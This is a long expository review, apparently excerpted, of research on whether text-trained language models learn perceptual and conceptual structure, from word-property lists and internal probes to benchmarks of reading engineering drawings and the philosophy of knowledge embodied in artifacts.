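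The highest average correlation between models and people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment, with 236 other abstract words and different categories, the corresponding figures were 0.36 and 0.91. In the first experiment, models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned inner states less often. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different nouns. The models' answers were much more like one another's than like people's, and larger models' answers were no closer to people's.

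These figures are for abstract words. The correlations for 119 concrete words were higher, between 0.29 and 0.53, but still far below the agreement between groups of people, which was above 0.9.

Some of the gap may come from how the people and models were compared. The people in the first experiment responded to German words, while the models received English translations. The human figure of 0.97 also comes from comparing the averages of two groups, and averaging cancels out individual quirks. One person listing four properties for each noun would probably score well below that. The researchers ran each model about ten times, but ten runs of one model are more like one person answering repeatedly than like ten people. When they ran one small model 100 times, its correlation rose only from 0.31 to 0.32.

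An AI model also sorted the answers into categories. When a person sorted the answers of three leading models instead, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01.

### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

Other studies have found much closer agreement with people. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's models could predict how similar people find different pitches, colors and tastes. The models may have done well partly because judging whether two notes sound alike doesn't require deciding how strongly people experience a note.

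In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3, a model trained only to predict text, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it produce the word for each. Given 24 examples of the task, it produced the exact word about 89 percent of the time. The researchers also recorded the internal state that the model formed from each description. Predictions based on these states agreed with people's judgments, although the researchers never asked the model for judgments of its own.

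For example, the states predicted how people rank animals by speed or size. The correlation between the predictions and people's ratings was above 0.5 on 48 of 52 such scales, with a median of 0.82. The states were less useful for predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. They gave the right answer 52 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, and people disagree too much for any method to be right more than about 68 percent of the time. The predictions were least accurate when people had relied mainly on color or texture, and color was also what people born blind knew least about.

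These successes are compatible with the poor results from free lists. A rating question specifies which property to consider, so the model only has to retrieve what it has learned about it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues retrieved this information themselves by reading the model's internal states. In a free list, the model has to select the property, and training on prediction makes it favor what people tend to write next. After "justice", people are more likely to write "law" than to describe the anger of being cheated. Chlapanis and colleagues give a similar explanation for the excess of word associations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues add that models produce text one token at a time, without necessarily drawing on their conceptual structure.

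This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. The ratings and the free lists used different words, and a model that omits a property from a list of four might still use it when a task depends on it. A more direct test would be to ask a model whether a bare steel handle gets hot over a campfire, and then, without mentioning heat, ask it to design a camping pan. A model that answered correctly but designed a pan with a bare steel handle would have failed to apply knowledge it had stated.

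## Does perceptual structure form inside models trained on text?

A model can contain information that doesn't show up in its answers, so researchers also examine the numbers inside it. In models trained only on text, they check whether those numbers reflect the structure of human perception, such as which colors look alike.

### Reading a model's internal states

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector, usually of thousands of numbers. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict a known fact from these vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

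Suppose a model's state for the name of a city has only two numbers, *a* and *b*, which are 1 and 3 for Rome, 3 and 2.5 for Oslo, and 0.5 and 1.25 for Cairo. A probe that uses the formula 10*a* + 4*b* + 20 then gives 42, 60 and 30, which are the three cities' latitudes. These matches don't yet show that the states contain latitude, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three cities. Researchers therefore test the probe on cities they left out when fitting it. If the state for Paris is 1.9 and 2.5, the probe gives 49, which is correct. If the probe keeps getting new cities right, the states must contain information about latitude.

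Representational similarity works on internal states as well as on ratings. Because it compares only the distances between items, the two systems don't need vectors of the same length. Here are invented distances for three items:

| Pair | Text model | Image model A | Image model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple and pear | 1.0 | 20 | 45 |
| apple and hammer | 5.0 | 50 | 20 |
| pear and hammer | 5.1 | 59 | 50 |

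The text model's distances correlate at 0.98 with those of image model A, even though their scales differ. Image model B places the apple near the hammer, perhaps because both are red in its pictures, and its distances correlate at −0.34 with the text model's. Three pairs can easily match by chance, so real studies use hundreds or thousands of items.

Xu and colleagues used this method in the experiment where Llama 3 produced words from descriptions. The model's arrangement of concepts after one example correlated at 0.80 with its arrangement after 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. Other models whose arrangements were more like Llama 3's tended to score higher on tests of language and reasoning. So capable models seem to form similar arrangements, but this doesn't show that the arrangements match anything perceptual.

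### Colors, maps and pictures

Color was a good early test because researchers have measured how similar different colors look to people. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared these measurements with language models' representations of color words. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the distances between the representations closely matched the distances people perceive between the colors, and the match improved in larger models. Text therefore preserves at least some of the uneven spacing that would help a learner match color words to colors. Huh and colleagues reproduced the result and obtained roughly the same layout by counting how often colors occur near each other in photographs.

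In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the internal states that Llama 2 models formed when given the names of places, historical figures and works of art. The probes could predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people and works that they had not been trained on. This is weaker evidence about perception than the color result, because writers often state where places are and when things happened. But it shows that a model can combine many separate statements into something like a map.

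In 2022 Jack Merullo and colleagues tested whether a language model could use vectors from pictures. They connected a vision model to a language model through a *linear map*, which turns one vector into another using only weighted sums, and trained only the map. According to Huh and colleagues, the combined system performed well at captioning images and answering questions about them. A linear map can rotate and stretch the vision model's arrangement of vectors but can't completely reorganize it, so the language model's arrangement must already have been fairly compatible. The researchers still had to supply the link between the two arrangements by training the map on pictures with captions.

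Later work asked where this compatibility comes from. Huh and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which language models trained only on text wrote programs that draw pictures. A vision model trained only on those drawings learned to represent images decently. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Junlin Han and colleagues varied the text used to train language models, then gave the models visual training. Code, mathematics and academic writing did the most to prepare a model for reasoning about images. Descriptions of the visible world also helped, but adding more soon stopped helping. Text seems to prepare a model less well for recognizing what is in a picture, which depended more on the vision model and the later visual training.

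### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that these results are part of a general trend in which neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on the same statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same world.

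Their mathematical argument is about which things occur together. For two events *a* and *b*, *pointwise mutual information* is

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))].

In the imaginary weather diary, rain occurred on 30 percent of days, thunder on 10 percent, and both on 10 percent. The ratio is 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1), or 3.3, so the two occurred together 3.3 times as often as they would by chance. If the diarist had also photographed every storm, rain and lightning would appear together in her photographs about as often as "rain" and "thunder" did in her entries. Huh and colleagues proved that certain learners produce vectors whose similarities equal the PMI, apart from a constant. Two such learners, one given only words and the other only pictures, would therefore learn the same similarities.

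The proof assumes that every event has exactly one description and exactly one picture. That assumption fails when, for example, a diarist leaves out the rain because it is obvious. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that some information exists in only one medium. Their examples are the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, which is hard to put into words, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no image could easily convey.

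To test the hypothesis, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two lists have in common:

score = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*<sub>image</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>text</sub>(*i*)| / *k*,

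where *n* is the number of pictures, *N*(*i*) is the list of neighbors for item *i*, and *k* is the length of each list, here ten. If three of the ten neighbors match, that item scores 0.3.

Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16, which means the two lists shared 1.6 of their ten neighbors on average. Random lists would share about 0.1 neighbors. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the structure vision and language models share reflects subtle distinctions that people also make.

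### How much structure do the models share?

In 2026 several groups tested the hypothesis more strictly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity favor large models. Large models have longer vectors, which can look similar by chance when few items are compared. They also have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

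Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, recalculating the score each time, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the whole arrangement, but stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbor measure. They concluded that models are becoming more similar in which items are neighbors, but not in how far apart the items are.

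Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement about neighbors. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbor of a car may be another car because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, a vision model's nearest neighbor may be a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so agreement was still possible at that size. The score for vision and language also stayed stable when the list of neighbors grew with the collection, to 1 percent of all items. The two kinds of model therefore agree about broad groups, such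 as cars and birds, much more than about which two cars are most alike.

Missing detail in the captions explains part of this gap. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for another set of pictures. Agreement improved as the captions grew, but leveled off at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, the correlation between a vision model's distances and a language model's was only 51 to 58 percent as high as between two vision models. Among items within a single category, such as one kind of dog, the figure was 77 to 85 percent, so agreement about fine distinctions is substantial but incomplete.

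They also tested 55 language models and found that newer ones didn't continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the captions were partly responsible for this. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general-knowledge exam and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people wrote for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' content mattered more than their length. Scores on a mathematics test weren't reliably related to similarity to vision models.

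With the better captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than the two halves of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. Pairs of models of the same kind scored about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues used only 1,024 items at a time, so their results don't answer the objection about large collections.

Two papers from late 2026 differ on whether more training will close the gap. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report that no linear map fully aligns existing vision and language representations. They trace the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist in models of any size. Vision-language models built from better-aligned parts also made fewer errors. A linear map could still work well enough for captions, as Merullo's did, while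 losing information that other tasks need. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports results more favorable to the hypothesis, with language and vision models' representations approximately matching after a rotation.

Even perfect agreement between models would not settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough, because a correlation can be mistaken for a representation. It connects this to the *disjunction problem* in philosophy. If an internal state responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, we need a reason to say that it represents horses and is sometimes wrong, rather than that it represents "horse or cow in the dark". Two models could share this state and we still wouldn't know which of these it represents. The paper suggests studying what a model does with its states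 in actual tasks.

But a model does not need complete convergence to use recorded knowledge. A language model that groups knives with scalpels and apart from spoons has some of the structure that a vision model gets from pictures, and that may be enough to answer many questions about cutting. It would need finer distinctions to tell from a description which of two nearly identical blades is blunt.

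### Prompting a model to see or hear

Prompting also affects how closely a language model's internal states resemble those of vision and audio models. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to text-only models from the Qwen3 family and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. Each model wrote a 128-token continuation. The researchers averaged its internal states over the continuation and compared the averages with the states of a vision model and an audio model, again using nearest neighbors.

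In the largest model, the instruction to see increased its similarity to the vision model and reduced its similarity to the audio model. The instruction to hear did the reverse. For example, one caption described *nasi goreng Pattaya*, fried rice in an omelette. Without a sensory instruction, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's nearest neighbors included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural center in South Korea. When told to imagine seeing the dish, the model described the rice, omelette and toppings, and the caption's nearest neighbors were other foods.

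The effect depended on what the model wrote. When the researchers measured the states before the model had written anything, the instructions reduced similarity. Similarity also fell when they had the text rewritten without sensory words. Adding ten random visual words to a caption reduced it too, so the details had to suit the scene.

The model can therefore supply accurate visual details that a caption leaves out, which is good evidence that it learned them from text. "Perceive" is too strong a word, since the model receives no new information about the scene and in effect writes itself a better caption. Huh and colleagues had already found that more descriptive captions bring language models closer to vision models. The model can also invent details. When asked to imagine seeing a map of Suess, a place on Mars, it speculated about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and its similarity to the vision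 model fell.

The practical benefit was small. Wang and colleagues had another Qwen3 model answer 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures from their captions alone. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1.

### Does a model use the structure that a probe finds?

Information can be present in a system without affecting what the system does. For example, if a bank numbers its accounts in the order they were opened, a probe could recover from the account numbers which customers joined first, even if none of the bank's software uses that fact. A complicated probe can also compute an answer that the model never computed. Similarity scores have the same weakness, since two models can share a structure that neither uses.

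To answer this objection, researchers have to change the internal state and check whether the model's behavior changes. The Othello experiment did this with a model's record of the board. The similarity scores for vision and language models don't involve such a test. Merullo's experiment comes closer, because the language model had to use the vectors it received to describe the picture. Wang and colleagues also intervened, but they rewrote the model's text instead of changing its internal states directly.

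In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a distinction that depends on how the physical world works. They gave eleven language models sentences about four kinds of event. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable.

To find how a model separates two kinds of event, the researchers took pairs of similar sentences, one describing each kind, and recorded the model's internal state at the final period of each sentence. They subtracted one state from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs. This gave a vector pointing, for example, from improbable events toward impossible ones. For each new pair, they classified the event whose state lay further in that direction as the impossible one.

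The researchers derived the vectors from one collection of sentences and tested them on others. The impossible events in the first collection, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, broke physical laws, while one of the others included biological impossibilities, such as being born with wings. In the models with 2 billion or more weights, the vectors classified events at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence. They also did better than random directions, which makes it less likely that the method would have found a distinction anywhere. Models learned to separate improbable from impossible events last, after the easier distinctions.

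The internal states also tracked people's uncertainty. The researchers trained a simple formula to predict, from a model's states, what share of people would call an event possible. For comparison, they trained another on the probability of the sentence. These are the results for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights:

| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from internal states | Predicted from sentence probability |
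|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Few writers are likely to have mentioned that nobody can clean a cloud, so the model probably inferred this from what it had learned about clouds and cleaning. Lepori and colleagues recognized that the model might not use these vectors. They partly answer this objection with preliminary evidence that adding the vectors to a model's states changes what it writes. A model that responds this way must be sensitive to the vectors, but it may not rely on them to determine whether a plan would work when none have been added.

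### Do written scene descriptions amount to a world?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, went further by disabling parts of a model. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what was happening. A note might record that a child takes a book from her mother, and the child might then ask what it is. The researchers gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for notes and one for speech, so nothing in the codes linked the "book" in the notes to the spoken "book".

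They then tested 100 nouns. For "book", the model received a note that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this", and had to predict the next word. For comparison, the note instead mentioned a different object, such as a toy. The researchers measured *surprisal*, −log *p*, which is also the penalty used in training, so lower is better. The matching note reduced surprisal more as training continued. At first, the reduction was greatest for words whose two codes often occurred near each other in the training text. That relationship later weakened while the reduction kept growing, which suggests that the model was doing more than memorizing frequent pairs.

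Language models of this type contain *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model makes a prediction. Wu and colleagues identified heads that carried information from the object in the note to the position just before the spoken word. When they switched off these heads late in training, average surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of other heads left it at 4.76. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, the rise to 5.62 means that the typical probability of the correct word fell by more than half. The model's predictions got worse without these heads, which directly answers the objection about unused structure.

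But the notes are a poor substitute for a world, because a person had already observed the scene, recognized the book and written the word "book" before the model received anything. The second code hides the spelling of that word, but the model still only has to learn that two vocabularies correspond, as translation software does from parallel texts. Wu and colleagues themselves say that this experiment can be seen as a study of *symbol binding*, meaning how a model connects symbols with one another.

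Their second experiment is closer to grounding. They replaced the notes with photographs, converted to vectors by a vision model trained only on images. To create a mismatch, they painted over the object with an image generator. The matching photograph again made the correct word easier to predict, although the effect was smaller. In one test, switching off the relevant heads raised surprisal from 7.76 to 8.95, while switching off other heads raised it to 8.15. Nobody had named the object for the model in advance, so it had to connect the word to a pattern from a camera. But a model trained this way is no longer text-only, so the result shows how a model can link words to images once it receives them, not that text alone provides the link.

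Wu and colleagues also found many heads with the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a full-scale vision-language model with 7 billion weights. They have not yet systematically tested whether the model depends on these heads.

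## What knowledge do diagrams hold, and can AI systems read them?

People use diagrams to record much of what they know about objects. A diagram usually looks less like its subject than a photograph does. In a drawing of a mug, for example, a dashed line can stand for the inside wall, which is hidden from that side. Reading a diagram therefore takes more than linking words to pictures.

### The same information with less searching

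In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) compared diagrams with sentences. They called two representations *informationally equivalent* if a reader can infer from each everything that is in the other. They are also *computationally equivalent* if every inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other. A diagram and a paragraph can hold the same information and still differ greatly in how easy they are to use.

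Their main example is a physics problem. A rope runs over pulley A, with weight 1 on its left end and weight 2 on its right. Pulley A hangs from the left end of a second rope, which goes over pulley B, down under pulley C, and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and weight 2 hangs from pulley C as well as from the first rope. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, there is no friction, and nothing moves. How many times heavier is weight 2 than weight 1?

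Everyone Larkin and Simon watched reached for pencil and paper to draw a sketch. The reasoning itself is simple if weight 1 counts as one unit:

1. Weight 1 hangs only from the first rope, so that rope pulls with a force of 1.
2. A rope pulls equally on both sides of a pulley, so the first rope also pulls up on weight 2 with a force of 1.
3. The two sides of the first rope pull pulley A down with a force of 1 + 1 = 2, so the second rope must hold it up with a force of 2.
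4. The second rope pulls with a force of 2 along its whole length, including both sides of pulley C, so it lifts pulley C with a force of 2 + 2 = 4.
5. Weight 2 gets 4 from pulley C and 1 from the first rope, so it weighs 5.

Most of the work in solving the problem is finding the facts that each step needs. Larkin and Simon calculated that a reader who had the problem as a list of statements, and went through the list in order, would have to search 138 items. The last step alone would take 31, because the reader would have to find two ropes that the list mentions far apart and then check that no other rope holds weight 2. In a diagram, everything that holds weight 2 meets at weight 2, so a reader who can take in one place at a time and move to whatever connects to it hardly needs to search.

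*Why Diagrams Are (Sometimes) Six Times Easier than Words* (2004) describes an experiment in which people solved versions of this problem from a diagram, a table or sentences. Cheng (2016) reports a six-fold benefit of diagrams over sentences.

Drawing can also show things that the sentences never mention. When a line crosses two parallel lines, it forms eight angles. A problem can describe the lines without mentioning the angles, but someone who draws the lines can see all eight.

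Larkin and Simon stressed that how much a diagram helps depends on the reader. Physics students who haven't learned to draw conclusions from diagrams find them largely useless. The figure of 138 also assumes a reader who goes through the statements in order. A language model doesn't, because its attention heads can carry information directly from any earlier token. So the pulley problem explains why people draw sketches, but it doesn't show that a text-only model would struggle with the sentences.

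### What a reader must bring to a drawing

Engineers usually draw an object as several flat views, for example from the front, from above and from one side. A cylinder appears as a circle in one view and a rectangle in another, and the reader has to combine them. Conventions for arranging the views differ. American drawings usually put the view from the right on the right of the front view, while most European drawings put it on the left. A reader who assumed the wrong convention could drill a hole in the wrong side of the part.

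Other conventions specify how exact the part has to be. If a drawing gives a diameter as 30 mm with +0.02 and −0.01 beside it, any diameter from 29.99 to 30.02 mm is acceptable. These limits are called *tolerances*. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample drawing whose notes cite two Chinese national standards for all the dimensions without their own tolerances. The drawing is incomplete without those standards, which a machinist has to look up or remember.

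To read a diagram, a reader needs to see the marks, know the conventions, and picture the object or process that the marks describe. Text can supply most of the conventions, because engineers have recorded them in standards and textbooks, although some companies have unrecorded habits. Text about drawings in general can't supply the marks on a particular sheet. It is less clear whether text can supply the ability to picture what the marks describe. A reader can calculate some shapes from written dimensions, but models from 2024 did badly when researchers asked them in words about folding, turning and cutting shapes.

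### A drawing as code

A text-only model can receive a drawing's marks as code or coordinates. Suppose a file describes a rectangular plate with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (60, 40), and a round hole of radius 12 centered at (50, 20). Anyone who saw the picture would notice that the hole breaks through the right edge. A model with only the numbers has to calculate that the hole extends to 50 + 12 = 62, while the plate ends at 60. The arithmetic is easy, but the model has to identify which calculation to do, and a drawing with 1,000 lines has 499,500 pairs of lines that might touch. Larkin and Simon made a similar point about graphs, where people easily spot a peak that they would miss in a table of the same points.

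Text-only models can work in this format to some extent, since they have written code for drawings that a vision model then used to learn to represent images. Code can also hold more information than the picture. A design file may label a circle as a hole and record which part it belongs to, while a scan of the printed sheet shows only the printed marks. Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026) tested models only on images of architectural drawings in *AECV-Bench*, and they acknowledge that this leaves out models that could use the geometry and labels in design files.

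Software can also turn a picture into code. Doris's *Vision-Language Models for Engineering Design* describes CAD-Coder, a model trained on 163,671 pairs of images and the code for the objects they show. On 100 test images, all its code was valid, and the resulting shapes were closer to the correct ones than those from the other models tested. A system like this could transcribe drawings for a text-only model, though it would pass on any mistakes.

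### How well do models see the marks?

Models that accept images read printed words on drawings well. MechVQA contains 20,778 questions about 3,281 mechanical drawings. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 98 percent on the questions about text and tables. In AECV-Bench, the best models answered up to 95 percent of such questions correctly.

*Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) uses diagrams from US military repair manuals. Most of these diagrams show an assembly with a number beside each part. The researchers gave four models 494 of the diagrams and asked for a list of every numbered part. The models' lists included 61 to 87 percent of the correct numbers. The researchers treat this as evidence that the models identified the parts. But the measure covers only the numbers and has no penalty for extra ones, so a model could do well by listing every number from 1 to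 30.

The models' descriptions of the parts scored only 0.03 to 0.18 out of 1, but these scores are misleadingly low. The official descriptions come from a parts table that the models didn't receive. The scoring also compares exact words and, according to the published formula, splits text only at spaces. By that formula, "self-locking nut" gets no credit against the manual's "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE" because the commas count as part of the words.

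In a separate test of 60 questions, the models also received the parts tables. An AI judge gave their answers average scores of 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5. The models often found the right region of the diagram but got a quantity or part name wrong.

Small marks on large sheets are a more serious problem. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with 377 questions about 107 complete sheets from mechanical engineering, architecture and transportation. An answer counted only if every essential detail was right. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 53 percent.

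The researchers then gave four models each sheet together with four overlapping sections cut from it. The average score rose from 36 to 49 percent, even though the sections added no new information. Software often shrinks large images before a model receives them, so fine print and thin lines may have disappeared from the full sheets. An engineer could look more closely at the same sheet. The researchers didn't test any engineers, so we can't tell how far 53 percent is from expert performance.

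### Do models know the conventions?

Kondratenko and colleagues asked ten models to count four things on 120 floor plans. Gemini 3 Pro counted the bedrooms correctly on 89 percent of the plans, but the doors on only 39 percent and the windows on 34 percent. Bedrooms often have a printed label, while a hinged door is usually drawn as a gap in a wall with an arc showing how it swings.

The prompt explained what the arc means and told the models to count only doors drawn with one, count each half of a double door separately, and treat sliding openings as windows. Having these rules in words was not enough, because the models also had to apply them to dozens of small marks without missing any or counting one twice. The scoring was also strict, given that Gemini's door counts were off by only 15 percent on average. Some rules, such as counting French doors as windows, would confuse people too.

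The way Kou and colleagues built MechVQA provides clearer evidence that AI models have trouble with drawing conventions. Models first drafted a description of each drawing, and trained graduate students then corrected it. In the descriptions the researchers audited, the students had changed the number of views 42 percent of the time and the number of section views, which show an object as if cut open, 38 percent of the time. The models often mistook a small view of one detail for a full side or top view, but they got the general category of the part wrong only 1 percent of the time.

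Kou and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights, to read mechanical drawings. They first trained it on example answers, then used reinforcement learning. These are its scores on some of the tasks, in percent, with those of two much larger general models:

| Task | Small model, untrained | After examples | After reinforcement learning | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
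| Text and tables | 89 | 98 | 98 | 93 | 98 |
| Dimensions and symbols | 77 | 85 | 91 | 85 | 88 |
| Finding mistakes in a drawing | 63 | 84 | 87 | 71 | 78 |
| How parts fit together | 22 | 40 | 84 | 60 | 46 |
| Matching different views | 20 | 44 | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| All questions | 60 | 76 | 85 | 75 | 77 |

The researchers trained the model on examples without changing the part that converts images into vectors, and the overall score still rose from 60 to 76 percent. The vectors must already have contained much of the necessary information, which the rest of the model learned to use. It probably learned some drafting conventions, but it may also have learned which kinds of answers score well on the benchmark.

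All the models' scores may be somewhat too high. For many questions, the researchers had several AI models answer, accepted the majority's answer as correct, and discarded the question if there was no clear majority. This removes some of the questions that models find hardest, and it can cause a mistake that most models share to be counted as the correct answer.

### Can models picture what a drawing shows?

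Matching views comes closest to testing whether a model can picture an object, because it requires working out which shape would produce all the views. Every general model in MechVQA had among its lowest scores on this task, and none scored above 62 percent. All the scores are multiples of 2 percent, so the task probably has only about 50 questions, which is too few to rank the leading models. But the gap between 62 percent on matching views and 98 percent on text and tables is far too large to be chance.

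Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted a sample of errors. Only 12 percent came from misreading a single number, symbol or shape. Connecting a correct reading to the wrong object caused 17 percent, and getting a relation wrong, such as which lines connect or which features match across views, caused 47 percent. The other 23 percent came from combining the evidence, for example in a calculation. Some of the relation errors probably happened because the model couldn't see the details clearly, since a model that can't make out a thin line can't tell what it connects. The improvement from adding sections of the sheet also suggests this.

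Some diagrams require the reader to picture a process, such as water pressing on a gate. Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, collected 696 problems with such diagrams in a benchmark called EngVQA. They graded each solution in eight stages, and a mistake in one stage lowered the scores of later stages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.9 out of 10 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.7, though neither was a leading model by 2026. The scores also depend heavily on the grading method. An AI judge that graded all the stages at once gave Gemini about 8 out of 10.

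A preliminary study of an older Gemini model is more useful for separating the types of error. Arithmetic mistakes were among the most common overall, but in some topics, including the twisting of shafts and the pressure of still water, more than half of the errors came from misreading the diagram.

In better models, errors in seeing seem to fall faster than errors in reasoning. *MechReason* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,263 questions drawn from mechanical engineering papers, with charts, photographs and simulations as well as drawings. GPT-5.5 answered 63 percent correctly and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B answered 32 percent. Based on the paper's breakdown of wrong answers, Qwen misread or mismatched the evidence on about 30 percent of all the questions, and GPT-5.5 did so on about 8 percent. The difference was smaller for errors in linking the evidence into an argument,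 at about 25 percent for Qwen and 14 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 more often reasoned partly correctly but left the point out of its short final answer, on about 10 percent of the questions compared with 3 percent for Qwen.

None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra. It solved the Napoleonic cipher from an image of the letter, so it may see small marks much better than these scores suggest. But reading a cipher doesn't require picturing a solid object, so that success is weak evidence about whether it can match the views of a machine part.

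## What knowledge do working artifacts hold, and can it be recovered from them?

An engineer who has no drawings of a machine can reverse engineer it by taking it apart and figuring out how it works. This suggests that the machine holds some of what its makers knew, but philosophers disagree about whether an object can hold knowledge.

### Can an object hold knowledge?

Thomas Davenport was a Vermont blacksmith with little schooling and no training in electromagnetism. After seeing a demonstration of the physicist Joseph Henry's electromagnet, he built an electric motor that could power a printing press, and he patented it in 1837. Baird (2002) argues in *Thing Knowledge* that the motor itself bears knowledge of electromagnetism, just as a page of equations does. Davenport learned from the electromagnet and built what he learned into the motor, and on Baird's account he did so without equations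 or statements.

Philosophers have often defined knowledge as justified true belief. A motor has no beliefs, so Baird drops that condition, and he replaces truth with function. On his account, an artifact bears knowledge if it reliably does its job. He argues that functions share the features that make scientific truths valuable. A metalworker can rely on a light sensor without knowing how it detects light, just as a chemist can look up the atomic number of plutonium without knowing how anyone discovered the element. We also expect both the sensor and the fact to be dependable next year, and wishing can't change either.

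Baird's main example comes from the Second World War, when Dow Chemical was making magnesium alloy for aircraft. If the alloy had too little calcium, it didn't roll properly, and if it had too much, it burned during welding. Chemists could measure the calcium from the light a sample gave off, because each element emits light at its own wavelengths, and that light is brighter when there is more of the element. But photographing the spectrum and interpreting the film took hours, and Dow needed the answer before pouring the metal.

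*Encapsulating Knowledge* (Baird, 1998) recounts how Jason Saunderson and his colleagues at Dow replaced the film with electronic light sensors and the person reading it with circuits. Their *direct-reading spectrometer*, finished in 1944, displayed the concentrations within minutes. Within a month of its installation, it was analyzing 4,000 samples a month. Baird concludes that skills operators used to need were now in the instrument.

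The opposing view is that only the people who make and use objects have knowledge, and that an object is merely evidence of it. On this view, Saunderson's instrument measured calcium, but the knowledge of how to do so was his. Baird names the engineering historian Walter Vincenti as an opponent because Vincenti chose to study engineers' ideas instead of their artifacts. Charbonneau (2010) takes a middle position in *Extended Thing Knowledge*. He argues that some instruments, especially physical models, can be extensions of a scientist's mind, so the knowledge in them still belongs to someone.

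Baird accepts that even a spider's web exhibits knowledge of catching insects, because natural selection has eliminated the webs that failed. People who doubt this can instead call the web evidence of what works. Both sides can agree that someone with the right background could learn from Davenport's motor, so the dispute is partly about the word "knowledge". Using recorded knowledge depends on how much a newcomer can recover from the object.

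Baird admits that recovering a designer's intentions can be difficult. The sensors in the spectrometer were photomultiplier tubes, which people also used for jamming radar and checking grenade fuses. Someone who found a tube by itself might work out that it responds to light, but not which of these jobs it was for.

### Things that work for reasons nobody knows

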